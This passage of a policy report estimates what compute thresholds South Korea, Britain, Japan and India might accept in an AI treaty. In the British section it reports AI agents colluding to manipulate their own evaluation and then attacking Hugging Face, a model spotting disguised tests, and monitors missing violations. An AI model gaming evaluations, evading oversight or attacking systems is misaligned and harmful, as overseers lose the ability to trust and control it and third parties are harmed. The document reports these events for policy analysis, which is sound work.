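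Dependence on the United States also gives Korea a reason to favour a high treaty threshold. The contestants use Nvidia chips, although Upstage has begun to use processors from the Korean company FuriosaAI. Korea took its legal threshold from American practice, and as long as Washington rejects caps, Seoul has little reason to ask for one. Korea has more bargaining power than most fast followers because the Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. But using that power to win a cap would hurt Korea's exports, since fewer large training runs would probably mean fewer chips sold.

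Korea would most likely support reporting at 10^26 and could accept 10^25 with little effect on its present models. It would probably want licensing to start at 10^26 or higher, with its safety institute involved. It would most likely want any cap set at 3 × 10^26 or higher, or no cap at all. Confidence is high that Korea would accept reporting, since its law already requires something similar, and moderate that it would oppose a low cap. The cap figure depends on a frontier programme that has no lead company or published compute plan.

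## The United Kingdom: national compute and a campaign for international rules

Britain has smaller national AI projects than France and campaigns harder for international rules on advanced AI than most other fast followers. Both facts should make it easier for Britain to accept a low threshold. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who took office in the summer of 2026, wants the G20 to agree common safeguards while Britain chairs it in 2027. Neither his proposed safeguards nor British law includes a compute figure, so the best clues to the threshold Britain would favour are the size of its computers, where it spends its money and what it asks of other governments.

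### Isambard and the 2030 target

Britain's most powerful public AI computer is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has about 5,400 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each chip counts as one H100 here, because it combines a conventional processor with a graphics processor roughly as fast as an H100. By the standard formula, the whole machine could complete a training run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is above the EU's threshold and about nine times the compute SK Telecom used for A.X K2. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take it about 20 months. No single project is likely to get the whole machine for even three months, because researchers and start-ups across the country share it.

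The government plans to have 420 exaflops of public AI computing by 2030 (one exaflop is 10^18 operations per second). At face value, that would allow a run of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, as large as the leaders' biggest. The real figure is about a quarter of that. Officials rate Isambard-AI at 21 exaflops, or about 3.9 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip, which is nearly four times the chip's 16-bit speed. Half of this inflation comes from counting in 8-bit arithmetic. The other half comes from sparsity, a hardware feature that skips multiplications by zero and that training runs rarely use. If the 2030 target counts operations in the same way, it amounts to 20 Isambards:

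(420 ÷ 21) × 1.5 × 10^25 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days

A training run of that size would exceed every threshold now in law. But the target covers all public machines together, and they will serve hundreds of research groups. With a third of the capacity, one project could train a model using about 10^26 FLOP in three months.

The plan includes a £750 million supercomputer, also due in 2030. Mistral paid about $60,000 for each of its chips in March. If the government spent half the money on chips at that price, with the pound at about $1.30, it would get roughly 8,000 of them. They could complete a run of about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Chips bought closer to 2030 would be faster.

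### Cosine's half a million hours

The government also backs companies directly through a Sovereign AI Fund, which began with £500 million. The government added £60 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The total is about a fifth of the public money behind South Korea's frontier programme, and the British fund has to spread it over many companies.

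One British company, Cosine, is trying to build a sovereign general-purpose model. The start-up, barely three years old, presented its plans for the model, Lumen Sovereign, at London Tech Week on 8 June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*). BT, HSBC, Lloyds, BAE Systems and several other large firms signed memoranda of understanding to help shape it. They were worried about running their businesses on AI that American companies own and control. Four days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its best models, which must have strengthened Cosine's case.

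The government granted Cosine 500,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI. At the standard 35% utilisation, the grant is worth

500,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

This would occupy all of Isambard for less than four days. It falls between two limits in MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP and all training above 10^24. The draft would therefore forbid Lumen Sovereign if Cosine is adapting an existing open-weight model. If Cosine is training a new model from scratch, it could go ahead with approval from the treaty's inspectors.

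Constantin's description of a model trained on Isambard-AI fits both training from scratch and adapting an existing model, but Cosine's compute grant of 6 × 10^23 FLOP suggests adaptation. DeepSeek-R1 took more than six times as much compute, and even Motif's Korean model, which was well behind the leaders, took more than the grant would provide. A small company that wants to come close to the frontier with that much compute would do best to start from somebody else's weights. If Cosine is doing so, the strictest draft treaty would ban the cheapest kind of sovereign model, which almost any government could afford.

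### A medium-sized model or £20 billion

In November 2026 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, published a roadmap for British sovereign AI. It advised the country to build a medium-sized open-weight model rather than compete with the leading companies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, is a reasonable example of what "medium-sized" could mean. Isambard-AI could train a model like that in about a month, so Britain could follow the advice without buying more chips.

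Technology executives want far more. *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports their open letter, which warned that Britain risked losing resilience and influence. If half of the £20 billion went on chips at Mistral's price, Britain would have about 217,000 of them and could attempt a training run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, larger than any run with a public estimate. A month after the letter, the Treasury added £60 million to its fund, 0.3% of what the executives had asked for.

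| British project | Basis of the estimate | Compute available (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine's grant | 500,000 GPU hours | 6 × 10^23 |
| A medium-sized open model | Similar to gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 chips for 90 days | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| £750 million supercomputer | Half the money on chips, 90 days | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| All public computing in 2030 | 420 exaflops for 90 days | 3 × 10^26 |
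| Industry's £20 billion | Half the money on chips, 90 days | 1.5 × 10^27 |

The top three rows show what Britain could do now, all well below the leaders' biggest runs. The last row is a request the government has not taken up.

Most of the money in the October package went on protection against AI. HM Treasury listed £120 million more for the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. It also listed £165 million for defence against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber security programmes. Together these come to £415 million, about seven times the increase for the Sovereign AI Fund. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the same announcement that Britain could not afford "to rely entirely on technology built overseas", but the new biosecurity laboratory will run partly on up to £200 million of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

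### A country that says it cannot build superintelligence

Britain has no dedicated AI statute, and its ministers are in no hurry to write one. Narayan said at the Labour Party conference that the country had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

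John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position. Developers may train in Britain on material they own or have licensed. If they copy other people's work without permission, the owners can sue them, but that is a commercial risk, not a ban on training. The risk still affects the size of British runs, because pretraining takes trillions of words and clearing the rights to them would be slow and expensive. Post-training takes far less data, so copyright pushes British companies towards adapting foreign models, whatever a treaty allows.

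Narayan's remark is also relevant to a treaty, because a minister who thinks his country cannot build the most dangerous systems gives up nothing by agreeing that nobody should. He instead concluded that Britain need not legislate, and members of Parliament have been pressing him on this. After OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a Commons committee asked the government, in a letter published by UK Parliament, whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

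### Bletchley, Paris and the institute

British diplomacy on AI safety began in Downing Street in 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. "The pace of development was surprising even to them", he recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That November he hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, persuaded the United States and China to sign the same declaration there, and announced the institute that now tests frontier models.

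In February 2025, Britain's Labour government refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Officials said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The United States also refused, but Vice President JD Vance used his summit speech to warn against excessive regulation. The British explanation is believable because the Paris text was mainly about inclusion and sustainability, and because within days the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Sceptics nevertheless suspected that Britain was simply following the United States. Neither the refusal nor the renaming involved a compute threshold, but together they suggest that Britain cares more about an agreement on severe risks than about general statements of principle.

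The institute has given Britain a standing in these discussions that its computers could not. But it depends on companies, and on the US government, for access to the models it tests. American officials have asked laboratories to withhold new models from it, according to *Locked in*, an article by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank. In September 2026 Burnham was asked in the Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A treaty that gave the institute a legal right to examine models would be worth more to Britain than to any state without such a body. The lower the threshold for that right, the more models the institute could examine.

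### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about companies using AI to build better AI, and the government published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, summarises the letter. OpenAI says that each of its researchers now directs nearly six working days of work by AI agents for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic says that its models lead 26% of its research and development, up from under 1% in February. The evaluation group METR estimates that AI assistance has roughly doubled the speed at which models improve.

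De Zoete and Burnikell also described how companies are losing track of what their systems do. On Anthropic's internal platform, about 30,000 agents work at the same time. Automatic monitors flag around 100,000 of their records, and people read about 50 of those. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of the institute's test runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them. When the institute used the same model to check another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of the known violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.

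That summer, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI found out only when the victim reported the break-in. The best models may also work inside a laboratory for months before any public body sees them. None of these problems depends directly on the size of a training run. A company can find a better method through many small experiments, none of which would cross a compute threshold.

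### Four guardrails

Burnham answered the letter by proposing a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four guardrails he wants countries to adopt in the compact. Each is close to a duty that a threshold treaty might impose, and three would need a rule about whom they cover.

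| Guardrail, in brief | Closest treaty duty | What a threshold would decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Safety requirements, perhaps a licence | Which models must meet them |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Reporting | Which developers must report |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Licensing or audits | Which models the experts may examine |
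| AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | None in the main drafts | Probably nothing |

None of the four is a cap. The closest to one is Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control of AI, which would rule out some kinds of development at any scale. The institute will publish more detailed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. A British compute figure could first appear in those standards, because a duty to report incidents is unworkable until someone decides whether it applies to even the smallest developers.

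### Why none of them is a compute number

The simplest explanation for leaving out a figure is tactical. Stan (2026) noted in *'Rise to this moment'*, after Burnham's first speech at the United Nations, that President Trump has rejected the G20 push for global AI rules. The G20 works by consensus, and a figure would give him something specific to refuse. The principle that humans should control AI is much harder to oppose in public, and negotiators can add numbers later. Britain took a similar approach at Bletchley, where China and the United States could sign the same text partly because it bound neither of them.

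The government may also not know what rules it wants. Breese found it struggling to agree on how far they should go and which risks they should address. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Pagoulatos, 2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, likewise describes disagreements inside the government and a very tight timetable. Burnham admitted that he had needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister.

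The third possibility is that officials think compute is the wrong thing to measure, and the institute's letter gives them good reason to. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 within two years to keep forbidding the same models. If AI researchers doubled that pace, it would have to fall that far in one year. At that level, the cap would be lower than the run Isambard-AI can already complete in 90 days.

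All three explanations may be true, and the Miami standards should help show how much each one matters. If the standards include a compute figure, the earlier silence was mostly due to tactics or indecision.

### A trigger based on AI building AI

A treaty could instead attach duties to the way a company develops its models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, defines the two terms such a treaty would need. AI R&D automation is the growing practice of giving research work to AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is the endpoint of that process, when AI builds its successors without needing human intervention. Reporting could start when AI does a certain share of a company's research, and a ban could apply to development that no human directs. Some campaigners want immediate limits. In September, Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute,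 a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argued for them in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*.

This trigger would suit Britain better than a cap on compute. No British project is close to automating its own research, so the government could train as large a model as it liked on Isambard or its successors. The rule would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google even when their models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as most of the Claude models released in 2026 did. It would also cover the months of internal use that release-based laws miss. It would require measurement, in which the AI Security Institute specialises.

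Measurement is also the main weakness. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell true recursive self-improvement from routine AI development now that programmers everywhere use AI tools. A small British laboratory whose agents write its training code is automating AI research by the institute's definition. The figures in the letter don't share a common scale either, since OpenAI counts agents' working time, Anthropic the share of work its models lead, and METR the speed of progress. Anthropic arrived at its 26% partly by asking its own models to rate the work.

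Timing is another problem. If Anthropic's share grew by the same percentage each month as it rose from 1% to 26% between February and August, it passed 10% after about four months and reached 26% less than two months later. Annual inspections could miss the entire rise. Automated research is also harder to verify than a stock of chips, because nobody can count it from outside a building. The United States and China would have to let foreigners see how their best laboratories work, which they would probably resist more than a chip count. The institute's results add to the doubt, since a model that recognises 85% of tests could behave well only during an inspection.

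Britain would probably do best with a treaty that measured both training compute and the share of research done by AI. Every developer training above 10^25 FLOP could be required to report regularly how much of its research AI does, and to admit inspectors when that share passed an agreed level. The compute threshold would identify the companies to watch, and the institute would concentrate on a few dozen of them. A British project that used the whole of Isambard for more than about 60 days would have to file reports, but it would not risk a ban unless it handed its research over to AI.

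### Bringing in Washington and Beijing

Burnham is looking to the precedent of Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who used the position to get rich countries to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. But Brown was responding to a crisis that had already happened, and the American government wanted help with it. Burnham presents Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

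Many observers doubt that the United States and China will cooperate. Mathis (2026), in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, reported scepticism that either government could find the will to rein in AI, since they worry about different dangers. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, is more supportive of the British plan, arguing that Britain can lead the effort to prevent a loss of control over AI but needs both countries on board.

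Britain's ties to Washington make it a less convincing broker. Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States on the same trip to New York where he called for global rules, and Chinese officials probably noticed. The British government is still negotiating the Tech Prosperity Deal, under which the two countries would align their AI policies and develop standards together. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the original deal, mostly in AI infrastructure. The talks have stalled over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, and Washington has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. Britain will therefore find it hard to ask for a cap that Trump has already refused.

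The government's main reply to the doubters is that it will seek an international agreement first and bring in dedicated legislation later, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In the meantime, Burnham has spoken to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and has opened the institute's expertise to other countries. This order makes some sense, because a British statute could control few of the largest training runs, and shared technical standards can spread without a treaty. Japan, India or Brazil could adopt the institute's tests even if Washington did not. But it also weakens Britain's credibility somewhat, because Britain would be asking for rules that it has not yet adopted at home, whereas the EU and California can show other governments a threshold that they apply to their own companies.

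Burnham also cites a November attack on the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits. He said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation continues. If he is right, the attack gives Britain a direct reason to want limits on the leaders in AI.

### What Britain could sign

Based on planned runs alone, Britain could accept a lower cap than France. A government that followed the CETaS advice would need about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so with the usual error margin of a factor of 2.2 it could accept a cap of about 1.1 × 10^25. If it wanted to keep the option of using the whole of Isambard for one model, the lowest comfortable cap would be about 3.2 × 10^25. Even if the leaders' runs are only 10^26, Britain would still have a narrow acceptable range, from 3.2 × 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^25, while France would have none.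 If the leaders train at 10^27, any cap from 3.2 × 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^26 would restrain them without affecting any current British project.

The 2030 target would raise these figures only if the government devoted most of its public computing to a single model. In that case, the lowest cap Britain could comfortably accept would be above 6 × 10^26. Nothing in the CETaS roadmap or the October package suggests that the government plans to do this. A cap of 10^26 would still let Britain use a third of its planned capacity for one 90-day run, leaving the rest for science and running models.

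Google DeepMind is a better reason to expect British resistance. It has its headquarters in London, although Britain does not count as the home of a frontier developer because the parent company is American. A cap that stopped its next large model would threaten far more British jobs than one that stopped Cosine's. The government also counts the company as a partner in its biosecurity laboratory. The company would raise objections with ministers early, and Washington would object too.

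Britain would almost certainly support mandatory reporting, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP or even lower would serve its institute better than 10^26, which would miss most recent Claude models. It would probably support licensing too, provided that its institute had a part in judging the applications. Confidence in both predictions is fairly high, because the second and third guardrails contain much the same requirements. Britain could accept a cap of about 10^26 FLOP with little loss to its own projects, and it would very probably sign one that the United States had already agreed to, but it is unlikely to propose one first.

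## Japan: public money for a domestic model and a preference for voluntary rules

Japan was promoting international rules for advanced AI before Britain held its Bletchley summit. In May 2023, as G7 chair, it started the Hiroshima Process, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers that October. In 2025 it passed an AI law that carries no penalties. Neither the code nor the law contains a compute threshold, and until now Japan has had little reason to worry about one. That will probably change in 2028, when a company with state funding is due to switch on a computer that could train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

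### Noetra and the trillion yen

Japan's government began with a modest programme, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC). Since February 2024, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and its funding agency, NEDO, have used it to give model developers computing time. The grants announced in May 2026 are for narrower work, according to METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026). Nine projects will prepare factory and other company data for AI, and two will build models that control machines such as self-driving cars, drones and ships.

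A much larger project, FRONTia, followed. On 30 June the ministry said it would provide 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) for a domestic model to control robots (Tuoitre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026)). A new company, Noetra, leads the work. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda each took a stake of more than 10%, according to Adnkronos' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI*, and 44 companies and organisations have now invested. Engineers from SoftBank and the Tokyo start-up Preferred Networks will build the models, while the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) runs a parallel research track.

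NEDO's programme will provide up to one trillion yen, or about $6.3 billion, over five years. Press reports often present this maximum as the amount of support, though News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* says "as much as". The ministry has committed 39% of the maximum and plans to add more after the first year. If Japan spends the full amount, it will have put nearly twice as much public money into one project as South Korea has budgeted for its frontier programme.

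The government's reasons are mostly industrial. At the launch in July, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke of the problems caused by relying on foreign AI and asked for FRONTia to become "the banner of Japan's resurgence" (GENIAC (2026)). NEDO's project summary, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, lists money leaving the country and uncertain supply as concerns about building Japanese products on foreign models. Large Japanese companies already use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, and The Decoder reports growing concern about sending data on the state of industrial plants to foreign servers. Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, who left SoftBank to run it, calls the project a last chance for Japan (Stan (2026), *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*).

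However, Noetra will train on Nvidia chips, so *Japan's National AI Infrastructure*, by the market research firm IDC (2026), describes the result as sovereignty built on dependence.

In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Nikkei Asia report that the company was aiming for a model with a trillion parameters. Noetra's July roadmap does not give model sizes. It schedules a reasoning model for the fiscal year ending in March 2027 and a model that handles text, images, video and audio by fiscal 2028, with work on one that understands physical space continuing to fiscal 2030. Noetra is still hiring, with about 100 engineers and researchers planned for this fiscal year, and it does not appear to have released a model yet.

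Smaller Japanese models already exist. The start-up Sakana AI released the 30-billion-parameter Namazu Small on 25 November, and 日本時事新聞's *サカナAI、300億パラメータの「Namazu Small」 4倍規模のNVIDIAモデルも試験平均で上回る* (2026) reported that its average test score beat that of an Nvidia model four times its size. Sakana started from a pretrained Nvidia model and did the rest of the training itself. MIRI's draft treaty would ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. A model with 30 billion active parameters would hit that limit after about 560 billion tokens, an amount of training that a company like Sakana could easily do. The Japanese government is also a customer for small domestic models, since it plans to test five companies' models in its own AI service (Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*).

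### From ABCI 3.0 to 27,500 Rubin chips

Noetra's computer will have about 27,500 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Construction should begin in April 2027 and operations in June 2028. NVIDIA (2026) gives the computer's power as 140 megawatts but does not give the speed of each chip.

A comparison with ABCI 3.0, the AI supercomputer that AIST operates for researchers and companies, fills the gap. ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. Each is about as fast as an H100, so together they perform about 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Noetra's machine will be more than 30 times as fast at that precision, according to the Japanese edition of IDC's analysis. Rubin chips are 4.4 times slower in 16-bit arithmetic than in 8-bit, so the 16-bit speed is roughly

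(30 × 1.2 × 10^19) ÷ 4.4 ≈ 8.2 × 10^19 operations per second

At 35% utilisation that allows a run of about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The estimate is probably a little low because IDC gives 30 times as a minimum. Even if Rubin chips were no faster than the older Blackwell ones, the figure would be 1.9 × 10^26.

Noetra will rent computers from providers in Japan until 2028, and SoftBank has promised infrastructure. By July 2025 SoftBank had more than 10,000 Nvidia chips with a combined speed of 13.7 exaflops (SoftBank, 2025). That December it announced a platform of 1,224 Blackwell chips, which it can expand to more than 4,000 with a speed of 10.6 exaflops. This is about 2.6 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, close to Blackwell's 16-bit speed, so these figures don't need the kind of correction that Britain's did.

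| Japanese computer | Chips | Largest feasible run in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| SoftBank's platform of July 2025 | Over 10,000 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| SoftBank's newer platform, if fully expanded | Over 4,000 | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| Noetra's, from June 2028 | 27,500 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

Japan can therefore already train a model past the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on any of its larger machines. Noetra's machine would reach that threshold in about four days, and the Californian and Korean threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks.

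A trillion-parameter model would not need anything like that much. Suppose Noetra's model used 5% of its parameters for each token, as SK Telecom's A.X K2 does, and trained on 20 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

SoftBank's existing chips could do that in about two weeks. Later models could use much more, because a model that has to learn how objects move can train on video and sensor recordings, which are far more plentiful than text. But Nvidia also describes the machine as a resource for organisations across Japan, and few of them will want to wait while one model occupies it for three months.

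If a treaty counted 8-bit operations the same as 16-bit ones, Noetra's largest 90-day run in 8-bit arithmetic would come to nearly 10^27 FLOP. Japanese negotiators would have as much reason to argue over how to count operations as over the threshold.

### A law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Most of the Act sets out duties for the government. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and chaired by the prime minister, and requires it to draw up a national plan for AI research and use. Officials must also write guidelines that follow international norms.

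The Act gives companies that develop or use AI a duty to cooperate with the government's measures. If AI infringes people's rights, officials can investigate, then offer guidance and advice. The Act gives them no power to fine a company, demand a test or stop a model, although older laws on copyright, privacy and crime still apply. It defines AI by function, as technology that stands in for human abilities such as reasoning and judgement, and includes no criterion based on compute or model size.

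Japanese officials could look to South Korea, which had passed its own law five months earlier and later added a 10^26 threshold by decree. Japan set no threshold because its ministers wanted to make it the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and they saw public distrust and slow adoption as bigger problems than the size of training runs. The lack of a threshold is therefore weak evidence about what Japan would want in a treaty. The lack of penalties is stronger evidence, because the government could have asked for some and chose to rely on persuasion.

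### The Hiroshima Process

The G7's code of conduct recommends eleven actions to developers, including testing their systems for risks before and after release, publishing what the systems can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting the weights from theft, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. Nobody checks compliance, and each country can apply the code in its own way. This let the EU, which was about to pass binding rules, and the United States, which relied on company promises, accept the same document.

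The code covers "the most advanced AI systems", a phrase to which the G7 never attached a number. Unlike a FLOP threshold, the phrase does not need revising as the technology advances, but each company decides whether its own systems are advanced enough to be covered. A treaty that licensed or capped training runs could not leave that decision to companies, because inspectors would have to know which runs to inspect.

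Since February 2025 the process has also had a reporting system, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first companies to pledge to take part included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with SoftBank, NEC and Preferred Networks, which all now back Noetra. The system is the closest existing thing to international reporting on advanced AI, though companies describe their practices and don't have to disclose individual training runs.

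### Would Japan accept more than reporting?

All this suggests that Japan would accept only a threshold that triggers reporting. The inference that it would accept reporting is sound, because Japan started the existing scheme, its main developers use it, and a treaty would mostly add a compute threshold and make the reports compulsory. SoftBank might have to file reports at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and Noetra at 10^26, and neither would find that a great burden.

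Licensing would be harder, because Japanese officials have no legal power to refuse permission for a training run. The Diet would have to pass a new law, very different from the one it passed in 2025. Japan's AI safety institute, which dates from February 2024, could help judge applications, but its role is only advisory. Schwab and colleagues argue that middle powers acting alone can't write treaties that bind the leading laboratories, though they can build the machinery around such treaties. The Hiroshima reports are a good example, and Japan seems comfortable in that role.

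Japan does not object to binding AI rules on principle, since in February 2025 it signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Signing required little of Japan, because the convention leaves each state a lot of freedom over how to deal with private companies. Japan's domestic law also reflects the fact that the country mostly uses foreign models. Officials who saw no point in licensing Japanese developers might see more reason for a treaty that licensed American and Chinese ones.

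Japanese ministers have not stated a clear position on a binding limit. According to GENIAC's account of the July launch, Takaichi and the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, talked about factories, ageing and growth but did not mention limits on training. This is weak evidence of their views, because one would not expect ministers to raise limits at a launch. Takaichi also expected 80 trillion yen of public and private investment in physical AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2040, and these spending plans make it less likely that Japan would propose a cap.

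### How far Japan follows Washington

Japan might sign whatever the United States signs, regardless of its own programme. The best evidence is that in 2023, after Washington had restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, Japan imposed its own export controls on 23 types of equipment. China was a huge market for Japanese manufacturers, but Japan accepted the loss of business for the sake of the alliance.

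The dependence has since grown. Noetra's machine will be exposed to US jurisdiction, as Brookings points out, so Washington could stop the project by refusing a licence for the chips. Japan also joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance well before the EU. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling partner governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter may never be sent, and its immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but its wording could also cover a group of middle powers that tried to restrain American laboratories. Officials in Tokyo have probably noticed this.

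Japan departs from Washington's position when the stakes are low. It signed the Paris summit declaration, which the United States refused to sign. On nuclear technology, where the stakes were higher, it followed the Americans but bargained hard for itself. Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976, after winning assurances that inspectors would treat it as well as they treated Western Europe. In 1977 the Carter administration objected to a new plant at Tokai that would separate plutonium from spent fuel of American origin. Japan needed American consent and opened the plant after months of negotiation. It is in a quite similar position with Nvidia's chips.

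While President Trump rejects a cap, Japan is very unlikely to campaign for one. If the United States and China agreed on a cap, Japan would very probably join, but it would not simply accept their number.

The threshold Japan would favour depends on the date. With SoftBank's present machines and the usual margin of 2.2, Japan could accept a cap as low as about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and any cap up to 4.5 × 10^26 would restrain leaders who train at 10^27. A cap of 10^26 falls within that range. Once Noetra's computer is running, the lowest cap Japan could comfortably accept rises to just under 5 × 10^26. A threshold could restrain the leaders without restricting Japan only if they were training above about 1.1 × 10^27, which they may well be by then. A government content with the trillion-parameter model could accept a cap of about 1.3 × 10^25, though not the 10^24 in MIRI's draft.

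Under a cap that low, Japan would probably ask for an exemption for industrial and robotics models. The exemption would be hard to grant, because Noetra's first model is a general reasoning model meant for AI agents as well as robots, and regulators cannot distinguish the two uses by counting FLOP. Confidence is high that Japan would accept reporting at 10^25 or 10^26, and moderate that it would follow an American lead on a cap. The cap figures are much less certain, since Noetra has not announced the size of any training run.

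## India: subsidised compute and a history of rejecting unequal treaties

India's largest released language model took about a fourteenth of the compute at which the EU's duties begin, and almost any threshold under discussion would not cover its present models. But India's treaty history suggests that it would be much harder to satisfy than this implies. India refused the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the nuclear test ban of 1996 because it thought both favoured states that already had the weapons. It would probably ask whether a compute treaty favoured countries whose companies had already trained the largest models.

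### The IndiaAI Mission

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore over five years, about $1.25 billion at the time (a crore is ten million). Private data-centre companies bid to supply most of the chips, and the government pays part of the rent for approved users. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) lists more than 38,000 GPUs at a subsidised price of about Rs 65 (70 US cents) an hour.

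The full price is roughly twice the subsidised price. The average lowest bid was Rs 115 an hour, and Rs 140 for Nvidia's H100, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The first bidding round brought in 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, which are about equally fast. By the standard formula, these could complete a training run of about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. All 38,000 GPUs could reach about 10^26 if each matched an H100, but some are slower, and competing companies house the GPUs in separate data centres.

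Indian developers aren't using all the GPUs in the public pool. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard, and the government is likely to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad. It still plans to add 10,000 GPUs, and will buy five years of computing time on them to reassure bidders. Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian developers were struggling to secure chips, memory and power. Both reports could be right if developers want newer chips than the pool offers, or want their chips in one place.

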